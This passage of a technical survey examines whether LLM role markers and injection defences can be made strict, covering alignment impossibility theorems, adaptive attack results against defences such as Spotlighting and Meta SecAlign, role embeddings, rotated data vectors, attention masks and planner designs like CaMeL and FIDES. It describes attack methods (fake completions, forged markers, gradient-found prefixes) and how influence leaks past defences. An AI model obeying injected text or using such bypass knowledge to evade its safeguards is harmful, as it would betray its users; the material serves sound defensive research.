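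Pant and colleagues also tried five kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with a system prompt for a financial service. Both models refused the harmful request every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies, which the researchers concede does not strictly violate their property. They cite clearer violations from earlier work, in which meaningless strings found by automated search made several models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Those results prove, without a general theorem, that those models lack the property.

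None of these objections refutes the weaker claim that good behaviour on a finite set of examples, however large, does not prove that a network follows a rule on every input. Proving that requires a further argument about the network's weights, its architecture or the software around it.

Security researchers disagree about how much more they can claim. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it a structural fact that separation between instructions and data "cannot be enforced inside the model". Its evidence is that current models separate the two poorly and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably fixes this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model. The evidence better supports a conjecture, because measurements of existing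 models can't settle what a differently trained model could do.

### Behaviours that keep some probability

An earlier theorem is about unwanted behaviour of any kind. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training can make a model safe if it makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it. They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

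*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt *s* changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, so the odds in favour of the bad component become

[α / (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)].

An attacker can therefore use text that the bad component would be much more likely to write than the good one. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence sampled from the bad component adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. They then prove that some prompt brings the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad component's level, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that it needs a length of only

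(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences.

Suppose log(1/α) is 20, so that α is about two in a billion, and β is 5. Both values fall within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 148. The two components are about equally likely after four sentences, and the bad one leads by about 22,000 to 1 after six. Because the required length depends on the logarithm of α, the attacker would need fewer than three more sentences if the bad component were a million times rarer.

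Under some further assumptions, a protective system prompt only makes the attack longer, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. Generating *n* replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds (log *n*)/β sentences to the attack. If β is 5, choosing the best of 100 replies lengthens it by about one sentence.

The theorem requires a bad component that misbehaves after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. This is a stronger condition than a positive probability of bad behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at random in one reply out of a thousand, whatever the prompt, so that no prompt makes misbehaviour more likely. A fixed bad component would have to keep misbehaving at a higher rate than this, but the probability that the model does so shrinks towards zero as the conversation gets longer, so no positive α satisfies the theorem's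 conditions.

The exponential formula gives every token a positive probability, but this alone doesn't bring a chat model under the theorem.

The framework also leaves out what a role marker is supposed to do. In the framework, hostile text in the prompt counts as evidence about which component is writing, much like the model's own words. A strict tool marker would prevent this, because text on a web page would then have no bearing on how the model behaves. The experiments on role confusion suggest that real models often do treat outside text as such evidence, but they don't show that every model must.

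Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on examples of bad behaviour to stand in for the bad one. The original model began to misbehave after they fed it about three of the copy's sentences, close to the predicted number. The mechanism therefore works on at least one model from 2023, but the experiment doesn't show that the model contains a component of the kind the theorem requires.

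### Later impossibility results

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reached a similar-sounding conclusion without assuming a mixture. They proved that for almost all parameter values, a GPT-style transformer is surjective as a function from its input vectors to its final hidden states, meaning that some input vectors produce each possible set of final hidden states. The right input vectors can therefore make a chosen token by far the most probable, provided its output vector is suitably distinct from the others. To demonstrate this, they found input vectors that made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained.

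This is stronger than giving every output a positive probability, because an output can be possible without ever being the most likely. But the theorem assumes that the vector at every position can be chosen freely, including the system message's positions. A real prompt can contain only vectors from the model's table, and the author of a web page controls only some positions. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts.

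*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot at once be continuous, leave all safe prompts unchanged and make every prompt safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, or has no gaps. For example, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 by how dangerous they are, and those below 0.5 are safe. The program leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, so if it is continuous it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not safe.

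Real prompts consist of separate tokens, and a filter that either blocks or allows a prompt is not continuous. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a complete defence must turn two different prompts into the same one. A filter does that whenever it replaces an attack with a harmless prompt. Bhatt and colleagues also state that their theorems do not rule out better training or a different architecture.

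*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses the theory of computation to show when a program can enforce a policy exactly. If a model can produce any output, exact enforcement requires a program that can always decide whether an output complies. For many rules about what a piece of code will eventually do, no such program can exist. But a short program can check whether a reply contains a call to the email tool, so the result does not rule out a guarantee about tool calls.

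### What a clean test result establishes

None of these theorems rules out a trained marker with a strict meaning. Establishing that a particular model has one is a separate problem, for which developers mostly rely on testing.

Suppose testers give the library's model 3,000 pages with planted instructions and it never sends the email. If its true failure rate on such pages were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.001, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The same calculation gives a bound of about 3/*N* after *N* trials with no failures, so a bound of one in a million would require about three million such trials.

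The bound holds only if future pages come from the same source as the test pages. Suppose one page in a million from that source makes the model send the email. Then 3,000 random tests would have a 99.7% chance of missing every such page. An attacker can keep editing a page that almost works until it does, rather than sampling at random.

Testers can also run an attack program 3,000 times, letting it revise its text based on the model's responses. If every attack fails, they can estimate an upper limit on that program's success rate with that amount of computing power, but not on the success rate of a better program.

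### When attackers can revise their attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much revising attacks helps. The team, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. Their automated attacks generate texts, score the effects and use the most promising texts to guide the next round. The table gives results for defences against prompt injection.

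| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text, for example with delimiters | over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95 |
| Meta SecAlign | fine-tunes the model to resist injections | 96 |
| StruQ | fine-tunes the model on prompts with separate instruction and data parts | 100 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | screen text with a separate detector | over 90 |
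| PIGuard | screens text with a separate detector | 71 |
| MELON | looks for tool calls that recur when the user's request is replaced | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed sets of attacks had succeeded far less often, with rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The rates in the table come from several benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

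Most of the attacks against the fine-tuned models impersonated system-level prompts. The models had learned in training to resist some instructions in data, but they still followed text that sounded more authoritative. Defences that relied on delimiters or repetition seemed to change little, since Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without them.

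The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. A model that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against people. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

These tests used models that newer ones have surpassed, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. In the May 2026 test that Ye and colleagues cite, automated attacks succeeded far less often against newer models. However, Edelman and colleagues' imitation user messages still fooled Claude Opus 5 when the attacker's requests looked ordinary.

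These rates are not estimates for later models, such as the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Still, one successful attack shows that a marker's effect is not guaranteed in the model attacked.

A guarantee could also rest on how much computation it takes to find an attack. Cryptographers trust systems that someone could break in principle, as long as doing so would take far more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this from a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in a day. To give a role marker cryptographic protection, a developer would have to show that finding an injection is as hard as some problem that experts believe is intractable, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that it is.

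### Proving a rule for a trained network

Formal verification would go further than testing by proving that a system meets a precise requirement for every allowed input. A verifier can't try all the inputs one by one, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than 10²⁵⁵³ possible pages of 500 tokens.

A verifier can follow a whole set of inputs through the network at once. At each layer, it computes a range guaranteed to contain every value each hidden number could take. If the highest possible score for calling the email tool is below the lowest possible score for some other action, then no page in the set can make the tool call the most likely choice.

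However, the ranges are often much wider than the values that actually occur. Suppose *x* and *y* are copies of the same number between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes *x* − *y*. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges will compute a range of −1 to 1. These overestimates can build up over many layers until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything, even if the network is safe.

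Attention is a particular problem for role markers because the verifier has to prove how far the marker's score exceeds the other tokens' scores. If it can prove only that none of 100,000 tokens scores higher than the marker, it can guarantee the marker only 1/100,000 of the attention weight, even if the marker's actual lead is large.

Better verification methods can tighten loose bounds, but they can't prove a false claim. In Llama-3.1, Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens that work nearly as well as the genuine marker in an attack, so no method could verify that only the genuine marker has this effect in that model.

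Edelman et al. and Yang et al. could prove their bounds because they chose the weights themselves and made the necessary leads large enough. A developer proving the same for a chat model would have to work with billions of weights that were trained for other purposes. Bhatt et al. checked about 360 theorems with the proof assistant Lean, so computers can check long arguments about defences. But those theorems are about abstract functions, not the weights of any trained model.

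Verification also requires an exact statement of what to prove. Once researchers have identified the role signal, they can state exactly that "the role signal is 'tool' at every word of the page". They can't do the same for "send no email unless the visitor asked for one", because nobody has a formal definition of asking. A faithful role representation therefore looks easier to verify than a guaranteed effect on behaviour, especially in a network whose design limits how far other tokens can change the role signal.

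## Does labelling every token with its role make the meaning strict?

In a standard chat template, only the markers carry the role, so the network has to pass it from the tool marker to every word of the library's opening-hours page. Several research groups have removed this step by having their software give the network each token's role along with its number. The network then uses the role to change the token's vector or position.

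The library's software fetches the web page, so it can label every word from the page "tool", including any imitation marker. Even if a badly configured tokenizer turned an imitation marker into a real reserved token, that token would still have a tool label. Someone who edits the page can therefore change its words but can't forge their labels, as long as the software assigns the labels correctly. What the layers do with the labels determines whether they also produce a faithful role representation or guarantee any behaviour.

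### A vector for each role

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave each role a vector of its own and added it to every token with that role. At position *m*, the first layer receives

*x*ₘ = *E*[*t*ₘ] + *S*[*h*ₘ]

where *t*ₘ is the token's number, *E* is the usual embedding table, and *h*ₘ is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. *S* is a new table with one row per role, and training sets its values. "Saturday" now enters the network as one vector in the visitor's question and as another on the web page. In a model whose vectors hold 4,096 numbers, the new table adds only 16,384 parameters. Edelman and colleagues call vectors of this kind role embeddings.

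The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions with answers, and then planted commands in its input data to print the word "hacked". With reserved separators alone, the model resisted an average of 50.6% of attacks across four kinds. Adding segment embeddings raised this to 66.4% and hardly changed the quality of its ordinary answers. The most effective attack was a fake completion, which inserts a made-up reply followed by a new command. Resistance to it rose from 7.2% to 40.4%, so it still succeeded more than half the time.

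The gain depended on the separators. In a larger set of 17 attacks, segment embeddings raised average resistance from 24.8% to 51.0% when reserved tokens separated the parts of the prompt, but left it almost unchanged when typed headings separated them (24.8% without segment embeddings and 24.5% with them). Every token had an exact label in both cases, but ordinary fine-tuning apparently taught the model to use the labels only when the separators were reserved tokens.

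Attacks that adapt to the model reduced the benefit further. When GPT-4o repeatedly refined the planted text, a Llama-3-8B model trained on instruction-hierarchy data resisted 69.7% of the time with segment embeddings and 65.4% without. Adaptive jailbreaks, user prompts written to get around safety training, succeeded at least 96% of the time against both versions. Role labels could hardly have prevented the jailbreaks, because the text did come from the user.

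### A gap in the positions

*The Illusion of Role Separation* had found that fine-tuned models treat the earliest text as authoritative, whatever its role. Its remedy leaves the token vectors alone and changes the position numbers. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets position

*k* + 1 + *d*

instead of *k* + 1. Within each message, the numbers still go up by one. With a 50-token system message in positions 0 to 49 and a gap of 512, the user's text starts at position 562.

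Text can't create such a jump in position numbers, so it can't forge the boundary. But a position number alone doesn't determine a token's role, because position 562 would belong to the system message if that message had 600 tokens. The network has to detect the jump and compute which side each token is on.

The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted with ordinary fine-tuning and with the same training plus a gap, before the researchers added any examples aimed at the shortcuts.

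| Attack | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, gap | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | Gemma-2-9B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the prompt | 33 | 62 | 70 | 92 |
| Tensor Trust, forcing access | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped most against attempts to extract the prompt, but it made Llama slightly more vulnerable to one kind of attack. It had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's accuracy at checking real passwords was 96% with a gap of 512, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning. All the attacks came from fixed collections, so these figures don't measure how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about the gap.

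### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, distinguish only two roles, instructions and data. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For data tokens, the network splits the vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the vector for "email" was (3, 1). The word enters the first layer as (3, 1) in an instruction and as (−1, 3) on the web page. The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0.

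A later unit that computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ gets 5 for the instruction and −5 for the data, so it recovers this word's role exactly. A unit that computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ gets 5 in both cases, so its output does not distinguish the two roles. The rotation allows both units, and training determines which one the network has.

Attention can also obscure the role label by averaging vectors. Suppose a head puts half its weight on "email" from the web page, (−1, 3), and half on a word from the visitor's question with the vector (7, −1). The average is (3, 1), the same vector as "email" as an instruction. With thousands of numbers per vector, an exact match is extremely unlikely, but a near match could be enough for the next layer to process "email" as an instruction.

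To see what models learn to do with the rotation, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on Alpaca-style instructions, with no examples of attacks. They then placed an unrelated command either among the instructions or in the data. The separation score is the percentage of commands that the model ignores in the data, out of those it follows among the instructions. The table gives this score for four of the models.

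| Model | Reserved separators only | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

The rotation clearly improved separation, but every model still followed many commands in the data. The segment embeddings did no better than separators alone, unlike in Wu and colleagues' results, possibly because the comparison model here was stronger. Its prompt also stated which parts were instructions and which were data.

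The rotation lowered average attack success across all six models from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on injections like those Wu and colleagues used. General answer quality scores stayed within about three points of the ordinary models'. The exception was a separate test, in which the share of legitimate instructions that Mistral 7B followed fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attributed this drop to a brittle measure, because Mistral's general answers didn't get worse.

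A probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B could tell instructions from data perfectly at the input with either the rotation or segment embeddings. In later layers, the probe remained most accurate on the rotated model, while its accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the level of the ordinary model.

A second probe, at layer 15, measured how much each word looked like part of an instruction. It classified 39% of the words in planted commands as instructions in the ordinary model, compared with 15% in the rotated model. If the role signal depended only on the label, both figures would be 0%. The rotation therefore makes the role representation follow the label more closely, but not strictly.

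The label also affects whether the model follows planted commands. When the researchers gave the words of those commands unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed almost twice as many.

### Repeating the label at every layer

If later layers lose the label, a natural remedy is to supply it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, gave each layer *j* its own table of role vectors *S*ⱼ. If token *i* has privilege level *k*ᵢ and hidden state *x*ᵢⱼ at the start of layer *j*, the layer works with

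*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*k*ᵢ].

For Llama-3.1-8B with three privilege levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

They trained three models on examples of attacks, using either correct replies alone or pairs of good and bad replies. Fixed attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time, whether the model had reserved separators, segment embeddings or a label at every layer. To tell the methods apart, they used a much stronger attack that has full access to the model and uses its gradients to find a 100-token prefix that makes the model follow the planted command. The table gives this attack's success rate in percent.

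| Model | Training | Separators | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | correct replies | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | correct replies | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pairs | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | correct replies | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Repeating the label gave the best result in every row, usually with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The largest loss was 4.2%, on Llama-3.1-8B. But the training method also had a large effect. For Qwen2.5-7B with separators, changing only the training lowered the attack's success from 88% to 32%, slightly more than adding segment embeddings did. The attack ran for only 50 steps on the models trained on correct replies and 200 on the others. Its success was still rising with more steps,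 so a longer search would probably succeed more often.

Repeating the label across layers prevents an early layer from removing it for good, but doesn't guarantee that the signal matches the true role. Other features still share the numbers that hold the role vector, so certain text could cancel it. To prevent that, every layer would have to overwrite a reserved number with the true role. Kariyappa and Suh's method doesn't do this, and they acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee.

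### A separate stream for each role

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, drop the single sequence altogether. Their model processes a conversation like a table with a column for each role. At each step it reads one token from every input column and writes one in every output column, so it can start answering while the user is still typing. The token at step *t* of stream *h* enters the network as

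*x* = *E*[token] + *e*ₕ

where *e*ₕ is a learned vector for the stream. Each stream also has its own position count, starting at zero. A message can't end early or open a new turn in another column, so an imitation marker has no boundary to forge.

The streams are separate only in their labels and positions, because each token can attend to all earlier steps in every stream. One-way connections between streams could improve security, but the researchers leave them to future work.

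Two base models were each trained on a version of Alpaca without attacks, once with separate streams and once with everything in a single stream. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, single | Qwen2.5-7B, separate | Qwen3-4B, single | Qwen3-4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in data | 76.0 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| Tensor Trust | 75.6 | 54.8 | 74.6 | 47.1 |
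| Gandalf | 97.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |

Scores for following instructions stayed about the same on Qwen2.5-7B and improved on Qwen3-4B. But Gandalf attacks, in which the user tries to extract a password, almost always succeeded even though the user's words were in their own column. These are small models with little training, so the results are better evidence of what the architecture does by itself than of how well a fully trained stream model could do.

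### From exact labels to behaviour

Even a perfect label on every word of the web page wouldn't determine whether the library's model sends the email. That depends on the model's learned weights, which determine at an "assistant" token whether the model treats information from the page as a fact to report or a command to carry out.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tried to control this step directly. As well as adding a role vector to each token, they add a learned number to every attention score:

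*s*ᵢⱼ + *b*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

where *r*ᵢ is the role of the token that attends and *r*ⱼ the role of the token it attends to. Training makes *b* strongly negative when the assistant attends to outside text and leaves it near zero for permitted sources. If *b* were −5, for example, each word on the web page would have its term in the attention sum multiplied by about 0.007 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

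Zhang and colleagues aim to guarantee that outside text has no influence as an instruction, whatever its content. They report near-zero attack success on four datasets, resistance to attacks optimised against the model, and ordinary performance comparable to the base model's. But *b* depends only on roles, so it weakens the closing time and the planted request by the same factor. Whether the assistant uses the closing time and ignores the request still depends on the other learned weights. Information from the page may also get around the bias. If the visitor writes again after the model has read the page, the representations of the visitor's new words can include information from it, and the assistant can attend to those words without a strong penalty.

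The other designs have the same problem. A label on each token is easier for the network to use than a distant marker, which may be why labels help even when the training data contains no attack examples. But in ordinary training data the label, like the marker, usually matches the role suggested by style and turn order, so training does little to make the network rely on the label when those cues suggest a different role.

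Injections that imitate role markers would directly test whether labelling makes the meaning strict. Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies of segment embeddings, position gaps and parallel streams didn't try injections with forged special tokens. However, Wu and colleagues tested altered copies of typed headings, and Zverev and colleagues tested fake completions, which copied the headings in their prompt to simulate a change of turn. On Llama 3.1 8B, with injections both before and after the genuine data, the rotated model resisted only 15.9% of the fake completions, even though all the attacker's words had the correct label. The ordinary model resisted 14.9%.

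### Later tests by other researchers

In 2026, other groups began to use these designs as baselines for their own defences. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) tested segment embeddings on Llama3-8B and found that they raised the average share of attacks resisted from 20.2% to 76.8%. Meta SecAlign, which trains the model without labelling each token, reached 85.7%, and the paper's own training method reached 94.1%. Segment embeddings did worst against TopicAttack, which changes the subject gradually until it reaches the planted request. They resisted 50.5% of those attacks. Labels therefore help, but good training without them can score higher.

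*Semantic Overlays* (2026) cautions against comparing raw scores, because Zverev and colleagues trained their models from base checkpoints, while other defences start from finished chat models. It also reports that segment embeddings did better than the rotation against direct attacks on Qwen3, so the published results don't give a consistent ranking.

The rotation may also hurt performance more when a model acts as an agent than when it answers single questions. *Heads of Security* (2026) retrained models with the rotation, trying several kinds of data and training methods to make it as competitive as possible, and still found that it made them worse at calling tools. The original tests would have missed this because they covered only single exchanges.

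A model can also resist an injection by ignoring text that it should process. If the visitor asks for a translation of the opening-hours page, the model should translate the planted sentence along with the rest. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) took attacks that had worked on undefended models and checked whether, under each defence, the model handled the planted text faithfully as data or just dropped it. With the rotation, Llama 3.1 handled it faithfully in at most 36% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in at most 33%. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned what "data" means.

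### Text with more than one role

A label records how text reached the software, which may not show who wrote it. As with markers, if the visitor pastes a planted sentence into the chat, the sentence gets the user's role. An application could label pasted text as data, but people also paste instructions they wrote elsewhere. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to settings where the source determines the role, such as an email program in which every incoming message is data.

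When Wu and colleagues gave outside data the user's label, their Llama-3-8B model with hierarchy training resisted a simple injection 76.9% of the time, down from 87.0%. The label mattered, but the model still resisted most injections with the wrong one, so it must have relied largely on other cues. That reliance helps when someone pastes in a web page, but it also lets an attacker's wording outweigh a correct label.

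Labels don't settle the opposite case either. If the visitor asks the model to follow the steps on a web page, the model should carry them out even though they have a tool label.

The designs also differ in how they label the model's own output. Kariyappa and Suh put it on the lowest privilege level, below outside data. The original version of the rotation treats it as data, and Zhang and colleagues give it a separate role that their attention bias doesn't suppress. This choice matters when a model copies text. If the library's model repeats the planted sentence in its reasoning, the software labels the copy as the assistant's because the model wrote it. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the model can then attend to the copy without the penalty that applied to the sentence on the web page.

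## Which meanings can be enforced outside the learned weights?

Some tokens already have strict effects because ordinary code acts on them. One example is the tool-call token, which the network writes and software reads. Role markers go the other way, from software to the network. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) stress in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application decides whether to run the call.

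Software can also enforce the meaning of the end-of-sequence token. When the model generates this token, the software stops running the network, whatever else the conversation contains. But the model has to learn when to generate it, and base models often fail to.

For the library's email tool, the two steps are

P(email sent) = P(model writes the call) × P(software runs the call, once written).

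A planted sentence on the web page can raise the probability that the model writes a call to email a stranger. The probability that the call is executed depends on code, and a programmer can set it to exactly 0 for every address except the visitor's own. A web page then can't make the agent email a stranger, even if the model writes the call every time.

### Removing tokens before the choice

Constrained decoding applies a rule slightly earlier, before the software picks a token. If *z*ᵥ is the model's score for token *v*, and *A* is the set of tokens the rule permits, then

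P(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σ_{u in A} exp(*z*ᵤ) if *v* is in *A*, and P(*v*) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to starting an email call, 0.3 to starting a reply and 0.1 to fetching another page. If the software removes the token that starts an email call, the other two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The web page can't bring the token back, because the software removes it after the network has computed the probabilities.

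The set *A* can change at every step, so software can also restrict the output to a format, such as "true" or "false". But the rule has to match what the parser accepts. If the parser also accepts a tool call spelled out in ordinary characters, the model can still make one after the software removes the reserved token. Under constrained decoding, the model still chooses among the permitted tokens, so the page may determine whether the answer is "true" or "false".

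### Setting attention to zero

Attention masks do something similar inside the network. The software adds a number *m*ᵢⱼ to each attention score:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ + *m*ᵢₖ)

where *m*ᵢⱼ is 0 if position *i* may read position *j*, and minus infinity if it may not. Since exp(−∞) = 0, a forbidden position gets a weight of exactly zero, however high its score. Chat models use a causal mask, which forbids every position from reading later ones. Nothing on the web page can therefore change the hidden states of the system text and the visitor's question that come before it. Training plays no part in this, and the rule holds even in a network with random weights.

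*Heads of Security* uses a softer version. It sorts tokens into trusted text, untrusted text and template tokens. Like the attention bias of Zhang and colleagues, it scales each token's term in the attention sum by a learned number, but this number is between 0 and 1. Each attention head has a separate number for each pair of token types. The method adds only 46,080 of these numbers to Llama-3.3-70B and leaves its other weights unchanged.

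Because these numbers never reach 0, the model can still read the page, and the page can still influence it. The best attack programs trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended gpt-oss-20b and 10% of the time against the version with gates. A different attack, with full access to the model, broke the gated version in half of the cases, but needed about three times as much computation to do so.

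### How influence gets round a mask

If soft gates leak, a designer might use a hard mask to stop the model from reading the web page at the position where it decides whether to call the email tool. Suppose a summary position between the page and the decision can read the page, and the decision position can read the summary position. Let *x* be 1 if the page contains a planted request and 0 if it doesn't.

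- In layer 1, the summary position puts half its attention on the page, so its state becomes 0.5*x*. The decision puts none there, and its state stays at 0.
- In layer 2, the decision puts 0.4 of its attention on the summary position, so its state becomes 0.4 × 0.5*x* = 0.2*x*.

The decision's weight on the page is zero in both layers, but the decision's state is 0.2 with the planted request and 0 without it. If the next layer triggers the email call whenever that state exceeds 0.1, the page determines whether the model makes the call.

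To find such routes in general, let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if position *i* may read position *j* (every position may read itself) and 0 otherwise. After *L* layers, position *j* can influence position *i* only if (*A*ᴸ)ᵢⱼ is above zero. In the example, the entry for the decision and the page is 0 in *A* but 1 in *A*², because *A*² counts the two-step route through the summary.

Some methods depend on routes like this. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) masks a prompt from all later text but lets that text attend to a few "gist" tokens, which can attend to the prompt. Training therefore forces the model to compress the prompt into those tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) lets the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, which gives everything the model writes afterwards a path to the prompt's contents. The model's own output is another route, since anything it copies or summarises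 from the page stays in the sequence.

To block every route, a designer has to divide all positions into those that may depend on the page and those that may not, and mask attention so that the second group can't attend to the first. The second group doesn't depend on the page at the input, and this stays true at every layer because its positions compute their new states only from one another. The decision is then the same for every possible page, as long as the page's length doesn't change the position numbers of the text after it.

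*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a mask based on trust levels, with a proof along these lines, and reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded. But the paper's formula stops less trusted positions from reading more trusted ones, while the proof needs more trusted positions to be stopped from reading less trusted ones. Correcting the formula would still not protect the email decision. Each generated token gets the lowest trust level of anything before it, so a reply that follows a web page gets the page's level. Under the corrected formula, a position at the lowest level can read everything, as in an ordinary model.

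A complete mask does no harm when the decision doesn't need the page. If the visitor asks only about closing times, the system text and the question are enough to settle whether to send an email, and a different position can attend to the page and generate the reply. But if the visitor asks for an email to be sent only if the library is open after five on Saturday, the decision has to depend on the page, and a complete mask prevents that.

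### Fixing the plan before reading the page

CaMeL, a design from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), moves this separation from the network into a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planner model reads the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.

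If the visitor asks the library's agent to email them the Saturday closing time, the plan might be:

1. Fetch the opening-hours page and store it as `page`.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the Saturday closing time in `page`, and store the answer as `time`.
3. Email `time` to the visitor.

The planner writes all three steps before the interpreter fetches the page. A request planted in the page can mislead the quarantined model and so change `time`, but it can't add a fourth step or replace the visitor's address. `time` works much like a placeholder in a parameterised database query.

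A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. If the plan took an email address from the page, an attacker could supply the address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy could deny any email to an address that came from a web page.

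Because a plan is a short program, software can also check it before it runs. Nikolaou and Eckhoff's team translates the plan into a finite-state machine and uses a standard verification program to check that every path through it obeys certain rules, such as never sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. The translation assumes that loops may run any number of times, so the check rejects some safe plans.

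Planning first is also inconvenient for developers. They must document the output format of every tool in advance, because the planner has to write code that parses a tool's output before seeing any of it (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, the Microsoft design from Costa and colleagues, also labels data but lets the planner choose its steps one at a time. One label records whether a value is trusted, and another records who may read it. When software combines values, the result keeps the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text made from both. A text made from trusted and untrusted values is untrusted.

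A language model's output gets the combined labels of its entire input, because there is no reliable way to tell which parts influenced the output. With this rule alone, an agent could do very little after reading one web page. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

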